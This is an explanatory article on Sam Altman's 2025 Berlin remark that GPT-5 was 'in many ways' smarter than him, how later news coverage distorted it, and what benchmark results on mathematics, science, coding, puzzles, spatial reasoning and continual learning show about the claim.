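# Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5 is smarter than he is, and his forecast for 2030

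## What did Altman say about GPT-5, and when?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the worldwide race to build stronger AI began with that launch, according to Oman Observer's *OpenAI and SAP partner on AI for German sector*. ChatGPT runs on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-5, in August 2025. It was the company's newest model when Altman compared himself with it, and OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger ones.

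OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Some other definitions are much looser. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, explained AGI to readers of the news agency AFP as "human-or-better intelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. When Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, Fortune (2024) said that generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, aims to match human intellect, while a superintelligent system might far surpass the human brain in weighing problems and making decisions.

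In June 2026, news sites reported that Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 and that he thought GPT-5 was already smarter than he was. Both claims come from an interview he gave in Berlin nine months earlier, about seven weeks after GPT-5's release. His statements in the interview were more careful than the reports.

### The Berlin interview

Altman was in Berlin to receive the Axel Springer Award, a prize from the publisher of the newspaper *Die Welt*. The paper's editor-in-chief, Jan Philipp Burgard, interviewed him for the Axel Springer Global Reporters Network, according to *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, a TechSpot article by midian182 published that week. Burgard asked most of his questions in German, and Altman answered in English. The conversation is available as an automatic transcript accompanying the video on Dailymotion and as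 an edited English version from POLITICO Magazine, a member of the same network. The blog of meetrajeshwar has a copy of the POLITICO version, titled *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive*.

Burgard asked exactly when there would be a superintelligence smarter than human beings *in allen Eigenschaften* (in all qualities, or "in all respects" in POLITICO's English). That is a demanding standard, because a program that outdid every living mathematician but could not follow the plot of a film would fail it.

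Before giving a date, Altman replied, "I think in many ways GPT-5 is already smarter than me at least," and said he thought the same was true for a lot of other people. This claim is much narrower than the question, since Burgard had asked about humans in general and in every respect. Altman did not say in which ways GPT-5 was smarter, or name a task at which it had beaten him.

Altman qualified his claim almost at once, saying that GPT-5 could do things that many people would find difficult or impressive but was also "not able to do a lot of things that humans could do easily". Again he gave no examples. He expected this to continue "for a while", with AI systems doing some things extremely well and struggling with others, and people using them as tools while supplying the insight and creativity themselves. Researchers often call a model's abilities "jagged" when it is far better than people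 at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy.

Altman didn't say how long "a while" would be, and his next remarks suggested faster progress. He expected AI capabilities to keep rising steeply and saw no sign of a slowdown in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's launch. He thought that in another couple of years it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans could not make alone. To him, that would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". Altman had therefore replaced Burgard's test with his own, which an AI could pass by making such discoveries even if it still failed at errands that a ten-year-old can run.

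Burgard pressed Altman to name a year. Altman said he had learned how hard it was to be precise about a month or a year, even with progress this steep. In the sentence that became the headline, he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models able to do "things that we ourselves cannot do". This forecast sets no date for models to surpass people in every respect. He also expected that by the end of 2026 there would be models that would look "quite surprising" to anyone who had them in September 2025.

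Another of Altman's remarks was widely repeated. When Burgard asked what share of today's jobs would disappear, Altman preferred to talk about tasks. He said, again without giving a year, that he could easily imagine AI doing 30 or 40 percent of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future".

Altman had already compared himself with GPT-5 before it came out. On a panel at the Technical University of Berlin, he asked how many in the audience expected still to be smarter than GPT-5. "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5," he said, as Beebom's *Sam Altman* records. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that also predates the release, wrote that OpenAI's recent systems were "smarter than people in many ways". He had therefore used the phrase for models weaker than GPT-5, which makes it harder to read his September remark as a judgment that GPT-5 in particular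 had crossed some threshold. It also suggests that "in many ways" was a habitual part of his claim, though it was the first part to be dropped.

### The wording and the day

Neither text of the interview is complete. The automatic transcript on Dailymotion omits the date from Altman's forecast, so he appears to say only that he would be very surprised if extraordinarily capable models did not exist. The edited version that meetrajeshwar copied includes the missing words, "by the end of this decade, so, by 2030", and Fortune quotes them in nearly the same form.

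There is no good reason to doubt that Altman said 2030. The gap is most likely a machine transcription error, since the same transcript turns "Altman" into "Ortman" and garbles the sentence just before the gap. The words after the gap also support the fuller version. Altman continues with "And also if in 2026", and the "also" makes little sense unless he had just mentioned another year.

POLITICO's editors cut the interview for length. Their version omits the remarks about 2026, which are in the automatic transcript, and the opening exchange, in which Altman said that people would still have to work out what others want and find useful. Fortune's article uses both passages as well as his words about 2030, so its reporter must have had a fuller source than POLITICO's text. The article links its main quotation to a report on the interview by Business Insider, another Axel Springer title. The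 quotation has "extraordinarily capable models that do things" where both transcripts have "models that are extraordinarily capable and do things", but the meaning is the same.

Two remarks in the interview indicate that it took place on 25 September 2025. Altman mentioned "our recent announcement yesterday with SAP and Microsoft", about a cloud service for the German public sector. OpenAI (2025) published that announcement, of a partnership with the German software company SAP called OpenAI for Germany, on 24 September. Burgard, in the German of the video, said that Altman had met the chancellor *gestern* (yesterday). POLITICO's version mentions the meeting but omits "yesterday". The Bundestag's *Treffen der Bundesregierung mit außereuropäischen Tech-Unternehmen* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament, lists a meeting between Chancellor Friedrich Merz and OpenAI's chief executive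 on 24 September 2025, held at the company's request. The government withheld the names of company representatives for data protection reasons, but osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns* identifies the visitor as Altman.

Two unrelated events show that "yesterday" was 24 September, so the Berlin interview took place on Thursday, 25 September 2025. According to the government's list, Altman also met the finance minister and the digital minister that day.

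### From September 2025 to June 2026

Fortune published an article by Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez the next afternoon, 26 September 2025. Its headline stated that Altman thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 and that his rivals expected it even sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased the GPT-5 remark rather than quoting it, writing that the company's "newest AI model is already smarter than he is".

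This is a stronger claim than the one Altman made. It omits "in many ways", which loses the difference between being ahead on a number of counts and being ahead overall. Fortune also weakened the other half of his answer. Altman had said that GPT-5 could not do "a lot of things" that humans do easily. Fortune changed this to "some things" and changed the subject from GPT-5 to AI in general. The article leaves out his expectation that the mixture would last for a while. Someone who read only the article could reasonably conclude that Altman thought he had been surpassed and that the remaining gaps were minor.

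At TechSpot, midian182 reported the GPT-5 remark more accurately than Fortune did by keeping the words "in many ways". But according to the headline, Altman had predicted AGI by 2030, and the article described AGI as an AI "vastly smarter than humans", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. In the interview, Altman used the term AGI only while discussing how such a system might treat people, and he never put a date on it. The article also attributed to Altman the belief that AGI would treat humanity like a loving parent. He was quoting a hope of his co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and although he called it a beautiful way of putting things, he went on to warn against thinking of AGI as if it were a person.

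All of this was still recognisably news from September 2025. The change of date came on 21 June 2026, when Fortune published the article again in revised form. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, kept the headline and most of the text. The main differences between the original and the Fortune rerun are these:

| Passage | 26 September 2025 | 21 June 2026 |
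|---|---|---|
| Altman and the model | OpenAI's "newest AI model is already smarter than he is" | Gone from the body; a similar sentence stands in the page description |
| Date of the interview | None given | "in late 2025" |
| "Quite surprising" models | As soon as 2026 | As soon as "this year" |
| Elon Musk's view | AI will surpass the smartest human "by next year" | Money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future" |
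| Altman at the Texas data centre | "this week" | "this week" |
| OpenAI and Oracle's plan for five more data centre complexes | Mentioned | Gone |
| Closing note | None | States that a version appeared on 26 September 2025 |

Fortune did disclose the article's age. It dated the interview to late 2025, and a note at the foot of the page gives the date of the first version, so a reader who reached the end could tell that the article was a rerun. But much else on the page makes it look new. The date under the headline is June 2026, and the revised passages use the phrases "this year" and "this month". The rerun also says that an event in Texas, at the site of a large data centre that OpenAI is building with partners, took place "this week". The event was in the same week as the Berlin interview, so a second set of Altman's remarks appears nine months more recent than it is.

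The new Musk passage also omits the early date he gave in his original forecast. The headline's claim that rival billionaires expect AI to surpass people "even sooner" is therefore now supported only by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, whose date is 2027.

The closing note does not discuss the changes, so we can only infer why the sentence about the newest model was removed. The simplest explanation is that it was no longer true. By June 2026 GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, so a sentence about "the company's newest AI model" would have attributed an opinion to Altman about a later one. But the page description of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, a line in the page's code that search engines and social networks can display under a link, still includes the statement that "GPT-5 is already smarter than he is", without "in many ways" or a date. In June 2026, readers could therefore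 see the claim beside the new headline in a link to the article, but would not find it in the text if they clicked through.

The original version of *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) is now hard to consult because its web address leads to a version dated June 2026, which lacks the "smarter" sentence. The September wording survives on a secondary copy of the magazine's own site. Fortune China (2025) also reprinted the article in November 2025, with the English text below a Chinese translation, and includes the disputed sentence in the same words. Because the two copies agree, the wording of the first version is not in doubt.

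Writers who worked from the June coverage then dropped the remaining clues to the date. *The Road to Superintelligence*, published on the site Creati.ai on 22 June 2026, attributes the 2030 projection to "a recent discourse" by Altman. It doesn't mention Berlin, *Die Welt* or GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison and the 2030 forecast in the June 2026 reports were both nine months old.

### The "all-around reasoning" line

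On 21 June 2026, the day of the Fortune rerun, the news site NewsBytes reported in a summary that Altman had admitted AI still lacks the "all-around reasoning" needed for AGI. The quotation would be useful to both sides, since in it the head of OpenAI names what is missing.

Altman says nothing of the kind in the interview. The word "reasoning" does not appear in the automatic transcript on Dailymotion or in the edited version that meetrajeshwar copied, and Altman does not compare GPT-5 to AGI in either. Fortune's two articles do not contain the phrase either. The earliest known source for it is the NewsBytes summary. Altman may have said something similar on another occasion, but until an earlier source turns up, the words should be attributed to NewsBytes, not to him.

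The closest thing to it in the interview is Altman's remark that humans easily do many things GPT-5 could not. Someone summarising Fortune's shorter version of that remark might well have added an explanation, and weak reasoning was a familiar one. A day later, *The Road to Superintelligence* made a similar point, that the path to superintelligence requires "a fundamental leap in reasoning, problem-solving, and adaptability". That statement is plainly the site's own commentary and is not attributed to Altman.

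The two statements also need different evidence. Altman's remark is about results, so a list of easy tasks that GPT-5 failed would be enough to support it. The NewsBytes line attributes such failures to poor reasoning and calls that the obstacle to AGI. Supporting it would require evidence that the failures don't come from something else, for instance poor visual perception or a lack of memory.

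## In what ways was GPT-5 smarter than Altman?

Altman didn't name a task at which GPT-5 had beaten him, so checking his remark requires comparing GPT-5 with people like him. The fairest comparison is with able, educated people working outside their own field, such as a company director answering a question in organic chemistry. If GPT-5 beat such people at several kinds of demanding task, it was smarter than Altman "in many ways", provided "smarter" just means getting more answers right.

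OpenAI published its evidence on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Three of these benchmarks are directly relevant to Altman's claim, and they cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Comparing the model with people also requires a human baseline, which is the score a stated group of people gets on the same tasks. The baseline is good for mathematics and usable for science, but programming has only a rough substitute.

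The GPT-5 in these tests was often stronger than the one people used. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of several models. A fast one answered most questions, a slower one worked through hard problems, and a program called a router chose between them. OpenAI ran its tests at the "high" reasoning setting, which it described as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might get.

### Competition mathematics

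The mathematics score comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, gives them three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The benchmark consists of the 30 questions from the two 2025 papers.

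Without a calculator or any other tool, GPT-5 answered 94.6 percent of them correctly, or slightly more than 14 out of 15. The median student scored 6 on each paper.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), researchers in Zurich and Sofia, reported almost the same figure for the model in *MathArena*. They ran GPT-5 four times on each problem, and it scored 95.0 percent, against 84.4 percent for the top 1 percent of human participants. On the HMMT, a harder contest that university students organise, GPT-5 scored 88.3 percent and the top 1 percent of people scored 66.8 percent. OpenAI had reported 93.3 percent for GPT-5 on the same contest. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, chance alone could move the *MathArena* score by almost six points either way, so the two results are compatible.

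Some of this lead comes from not making slips. The newsletter Lemmata went through the AIME solutions of models older than GPT-5. One problem comes down to counting the pairs of whole numbers x and y, from −100 to 100, for which (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first bracket is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But the pair x = 0, y = 0 makes both brackets zero and should count only once, so the answer is 117. The models got this right, while many students wrote 118. On a geometry problem, OpenAI's model o1 set up coordinates and worked through the algebra, which succeeded but is not how a person would try to solve it. Patience and accuracy are advantages in a contest, but they aren't what most people first think of when they call somebody smart.

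GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of the model, is another reason for caution. It cost developers a twenty-fifth as much as the full model, yet Balunovic and colleagues measured its AIME score at 85.0 percent, also just above the top 1 percent of participants. Few people would conclude that nano was smarter than the best young mathematicians in America. The full model's AIME score establishes that it was better than Altman's stand-in at contest mathematics, but it is weak evidence of broader intelligence.

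### Graduate-level science

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

The benchmark suits Altman's claim unusually well because its creators also tested highly skilled people from other fields. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. These outsiders scored 34 percent, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the right field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after the researchers discounted questions that the experts later identified as flawed.

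GPT-5 scored 85.7 percent on GPQA Diamond with no web access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-5 pro, a version that spends longer on each question, scored 88.4 percent. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The outsiders' 34 percent is for the full set, but they would presumably do no better on questions chosen because outsiders failed them. GPT-5 therefore scored about 50 points higher than people in Altman's position, which is the best single piece of evidence for his remark.

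The comparison with specialists is less straightforward. The original experts can't serve as a baseline for the Diamond questions, because the set includes only questions they got right. In 2024, while testing o1, OpenAI recruited other experts with PhDs. It reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 had beaten them with an average score of 77.3 percent, but did not say whether the chemists, for example, had answered only chemistry questions. o1's scores also varied widely by subject, with about 93 percent in physics and 65 percent in chemistry.

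OpenAI wrote that o1 had done better than the experts on some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, but that this did not make it "more capable than a PhD in all respects". The same limit applies to GPT-5. OpenAI's o1 had already outscored the recruited specialists on this test a year before the Berlin interview.

### Programming

The programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives a written report of a fault or missing feature, along with the project's code from before a human programmer dealt with it, and has to write the necessary change. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every one of a set of tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and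 should pass if the change works, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent of the 477 tasks that OpenAI ran. OpenAI left out another 23 because they did not run reliably on its systems, and counting those as failures would lower the score to about 71.5 percent. The difference matters little for a comparison with people, but it matters more for OpenAI's claim to the record, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5 percent, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports.

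There is no established human score for these tasks, but the professional developers who screened them estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer familiar with the code. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 39 percent would take less than 15 minutes and another 52 percent less than an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. Somebody who can't program would complete almost none of the tasks, but an experienced engineer could presumably complete most of them, given the time, so GPT-5's score isn't evidence that it was the better programmer.

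### What the scores leave open

A model can score well on a test by remembering the answers, which may have been in its training text if they were on the web. Balunovic and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, using human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from this comparison.

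The 2025 AIME is less suspect, but it was six months old when OpenAI released GPT-5. Balunovic and colleagues also found similar versions of eight of its 30 problems online. The eight were mostly easy, and the researchers judged the effect on the overall results negligible. Only one HMMT problem had a similar version online, and GPT-5's lead over people was larger on the HMMT than on the AIME. Recycled questions are therefore unlikely to explain its lead in mathematics.

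SWE-bench Verified has a worse leakage problem. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI probed three leading models and found that all of them could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task, for some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question these models but did not test GPT-5 itself, so the evidence about its own score is indirect. The audit also found errors that made scores too low. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. One test rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentioned. Even a perfect programmer could have lost marks on the faulty tasks, which make up about a sixth of the benchmark.

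GPQA scores are also hard to interpret because broad knowledge can look like reasoning. The outsiders presumably did badly mainly because they had never studied the subject. GPT-5 had learned from far more scientific text than anyone could read, and a multiple-choice score doesn't show which answers it recalled and which it worked out. Whether this weakens Altman's claim depends on what he meant by "smarter". In everyday speech the word covers both knowing a lot and thinking well, and almost no one could match GPT-5's range across three sciences.

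Mathematical proofs give a better view of the reasoning, because a judge reads every step. Balunovic and colleagues had human experts mark GPT-5's proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 16 points out of 42, more than any of the five other models they tested but three points short of a bronze medal. It nearly solved one problem and scored zero on two others. To reach that score, the model produced 32 proofs for every problem and chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. One of the judges looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that, without the selection, the models' scores would probably have been below 10 percent.

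An educated adult with no training in olympiad mathematics would probably score close to zero, so GPT-5 still beat Altman's stand-in. But its lead over people looks much smaller here than on the AIME, and the medal-winning teenagers did better than the model.

Finally, exam questions are short and well specified. The AIME allows 12 minutes per problem, and each problem has exactly one right answer. Epoch AI similarly criticizes SWE-bench Verified because its clearly defined tasks are unlike the "messy reality" of most engineers' work. Much of Altman's work, such as deciding which products to build or whom to hire, has no predetermined right answer. OpenAI's internal test of professional tasks was closer to ordinary work, and GPT-5 matched or beat experts in only about half the cases.

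These scores are all out of date. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists a perfect score for a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* had GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent in October 2026, and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it no longer reported results on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation.

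### Earlier versions of the remark

Altman predicted at the Technical University of Berlin that he would not be smarter than GPT-5, on 7 February 2025 according to a PinkNews photo caption. He had first asked the audience who felt smarter than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and several people raised their hands. Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5* describes the exchange and mentions that he had called GPT-4 "mildly embarrassing". GPT-5 was not released until six months later, so Altman was making a forecast about an unfinished product that his company was going to sell.

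At the launch in August, Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, and OpenAI's announcement said using it was like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". OpenAI had been much more cautious in 2024. Earning a PhD takes several years of original research, while GPQA consists of problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve. The benchmark scores support comparing GPT-5 with experts taking an exam, but they provide little evidence about its ability to do research.

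In an interview around the launch of GPT-5, Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that an AI able to beat people in exams still does not replicate much of what humans are good at (transcript on Versolexis). His wording in the Berlin interview, "in many ways", is closer to this view than to the PhD comparison, and the test results support the Berlin wording better.

### A disappointing launch

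Many users were unimpressed by GPT-5. When OpenAI introduced it, the company removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and people who liked GPT-4o's warmer manner protested. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that the backlash forced the company to bring GPT-4o back.

Other critics thought GPT-5 had exposed the limits of OpenAI's whole approach. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying "My work here is truly done". He argued that nobody could still honestly believe that pure scaling, or training ever larger models on ever more data, would lead to AGI. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied that the company's scaling laws still held and that it had only begun to exploit the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason.

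GPT-5's scores were extremely good compared with people's, but its users were comparing it with the models they already had, which helps explain the disappointment. OpenAI's o3 had scored 88.9 percent on the AIME, 83.3 on GPQA Diamond and 69.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 improved on those scores by between two and six points. On some independent tests of abstract reasoning, GPT-5 scored lower than competing models. By the standard of beating an educated outsider at exams, o3 was already smarter than Altman.

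Altman answered the critics at a dinner with reporters about a week after the launch. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, according to a Verge report reproduced by OODA Loop. He added that developers' use of OpenAI's models had doubled within 48 hours and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Platformer, whose reporter also attended, wrote that he said the company had learned its lesson about withdrawing models abruptly. He apologized for how OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 but conceded nothing about its intelligence.

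According to the same Fortune article (2025), he also told the reporters that OpenAI already had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing hardware to offer them widely. When he compared himself with GPT-5 in the Berlin interview some weeks later, he therefore knew it was not his company's best model.

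## What could GPT-5 not do that people do easily?

Altman gave Burgard no examples of the many things that people do easily and GPT-5 could not. At the model's launch seven weeks earlier, he had said that it could not keep learning after release. Researchers found other examples by giving GPT-5 tests on which ordinary people do well. Newer models have since matched people on some of these tests, so GPT-5's failures are a poor guide to what AI could do at the end of 2026.

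### Puzzles with an unfamiliar rule

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed them to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and fill in every cell of the answer.

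In one puzzle, the solver has to colour shapes that have holes in them. Coloured rectangles with holes serve as the key, so a shape with three holes takes the colour of the rectangle with three holes. The solver has to work this out without being told that holes matter. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ARC-AGI-2* that leading AI systems had great trouble with symbols like these, which have meaning only within one puzzle.

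They also tested 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers. Each person received at least $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. At least two people without special training solved each puzzle in the final set, typically in a little over two minutes. Experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles made no clear difference to their performance.

"Easily" is an overstatement, because a typical person fails a fair number of these puzzles. People succeeded in 75 percent of attempts when averaged by puzzle, and in 66 percent of all attempts at single test grids. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

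GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent at its high reasoning setting, at a cost of 73 cents per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored about 16 percent. GPT-5 nano, the small version that had scored above the top 1 percent of students on the AIME, a mathematics exam, got 2.5 percent on these puzzles, which require working out a new rule. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5 percent as noise.

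GPT-5 had scored much higher, 65.7 percent, on the older and simpler ARC-AGI-1. Many of those puzzles have a single rule, such as "objects fall down", and a program can solve a good number of them by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine rules. In one, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, but a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline decides which side. A model may work out that the shapes should be stacked but miss how the cue determines the side.

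This gap has closed. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in a 2025 public competition scored 24 percent, and that by that December the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8, all well above the average human attempt.

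### Space and viewpoint

Suppose there are two photographs of a room, one taken facing the window and one facing the door. If a person stands by the sofa and looks at the shelf, on which side is the window? Most people can answer by picturing the whole room and imagining themselves turning round in it. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that spatial reasoning requires a model to combine several views into one scene and then work out how it looks from another position.

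GPT-5 was bad at it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, ran the model on eight benchmarks and set its results beside human scores. Four of the eight give an idea of the range, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark | What the solver has to do | Guessing | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI-Bench | Relate several images to one another | 25.0 | 41.8 | 97.2 |
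| MindCube-Tiny | Work out a scene from a few viewpoints | 32.4 | 56.3 | 94.6 |
| SpatialViz | Rotate, fold and move shapes in the mind | 25.1 | 51.3 | 82.5 |
| CoreCognition | Apply basic concepts about objects and viewpoints | 33.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 |

On MMSI-Bench, GPT-5's score was closer to chance than to the human score. It still outscored every other model Cai and colleagues tested on the benchmark, so the weakness was not unique to OpenAI's models.

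One example is a picture of stacked blocks, some hidden behind or beneath others. GPT-5 identified the visible blocks reliably but failed to infer the hidden ones. It also could not fold a flat pattern into a cube. The best models did about 46 points worse at mentally rotating solid objects than flat ones, and GPT-5 did worse than random guessing on the solid objects.

But GPT-5 was about as good as people at estimating the size of objects and rooms, and at judging where things are in relation to each other within a single picture. It struggled when the answer depended on something the picture did not show, such as a hidden block or the view from another chair. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still had this problem. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that it scored 50 percent on one SpatialViz task, against about 79 percent for people.

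By the second half of 2026, models had come much closer to people on MindCube-Tiny. People had scored 94.6 percent. Fu and colleagues measured 90.6 for Hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, 84.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 83.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best of these models was four points behind people, compared with an earlier gap of 38 points.

On at least one test, a model had overtaken people in real scenes. *FlowBench* (2026) asked about positions and distances in a scene after an imagined change. In real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question. On questions about relations, such as which of two things is closer, it scored 94.2 percent and people scored 87.2 percent. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie near another, the model's score fell to 85.6 percent and people's fell further, to 71.3 percent. *FlowBench* also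 checked whether wrong answer keys explained the human errors and found that they did not. But in simulated scenes, people still beat all the general models.

The new models do worse on other tests. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand relations that stay the same when shapes are bent or stretched. Its tasks include finding which sheep are inside a winding fence, telling a knot from a tangle, and turning pipes to connect them. At the easier of two levels, people answered 94.2 percent of the questions correctly and completed 99.9 percent of the tasks that required a series of actions. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 76.3 and 81.9 percent. On the full benchmark, the next best model was far behind GPT-6 Astra.

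GPT-6 Astra was uneven even within spatial reasoning. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), it scored 95 percent on questions about left and right but only 50 percent, over three runs, on questions about which way an object faces. Claude Fable scored 72.2 percent on the questions about facing. The samples were small, and GPT-6 Astra's average rose to 56.7 percent over five runs. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led all models at navigation but reached its goal in only 30.3 percent of attempts.

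### Learning on the job

Altman himself pointed to the third gap, continuous learning. At a press briefing before GPT-5's launch, he called it a generally intelligent model but said "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important", according to Windows Central. One of the big ones, he said, was that GPT-5 "is not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed". He said such learning felt like AGI to him. Semafor also reported this limitation, and that he still called the model a significant step towards AGI.

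For example, suppose a firm hires a new clerk and also uses GPT-5 to sort invoices. In the first week, the manager tells both that freight from one supplier belongs under inventory, not transport.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a computer compares the model's output with a target, or scores it, then changes the weights slightly to improve the next output. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When OpenAI judges the model finished, it stops changing the weights and copies them onto the computers that serve customers.

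From then on, the model computes each reply from its fixed weights and the text it is given. The manager's correction becomes part of that text, and GPT-5 can follow it for the rest of the conversation because it processes the earlier messages again for each reply. But the correction doesn't change the weights. If the firm opens a new conversation the next morning without mentioning freight, GPT-5 starts without the correction, just as it did the day before.

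A clerk remembers past invoices and learns from them. After a few months, the clerk handles routine cases faster and knows things that nobody explained, such as which suppliers tend to send the same invoice twice. GPT-5's weights stay the same even after it processes a thousand invoices.

OpenAI can retrain a model and release an update, but that is a separate and expensive process, and it produces a new model for everybody rather than one adapted to this firm. Training on new material can also damage skills the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right, since he and Javed have founded a company to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience. They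 argue that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so a model's approximations need constant updating.

The usual substitute is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5's window held 256,000 tokens, or about two to three novels, compared with about 8,000 tokens for GPT-4, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*. That is a lot for one task but little for a job, because it equals roughly 20 hours of talk at ordinary speaking speed, which a clerk might hear in the first week or two.

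Memory features extend this by saving text from one session and giving it to the model in another. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) describes several designs, including a notepad that the model keeps rewriting, a playbook that grows after each job, and compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the important parts still fit. With a notepad, GPT-5 could have kept the rule about freight. Such features work well for facts, preferences and instructions. They help much less with what the clerk picked up without being told, because a note preserves only what a person or the model has noticed and put into words. The system also has to retrieve the note at the right moment.

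ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, showed how much difference such features can make. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

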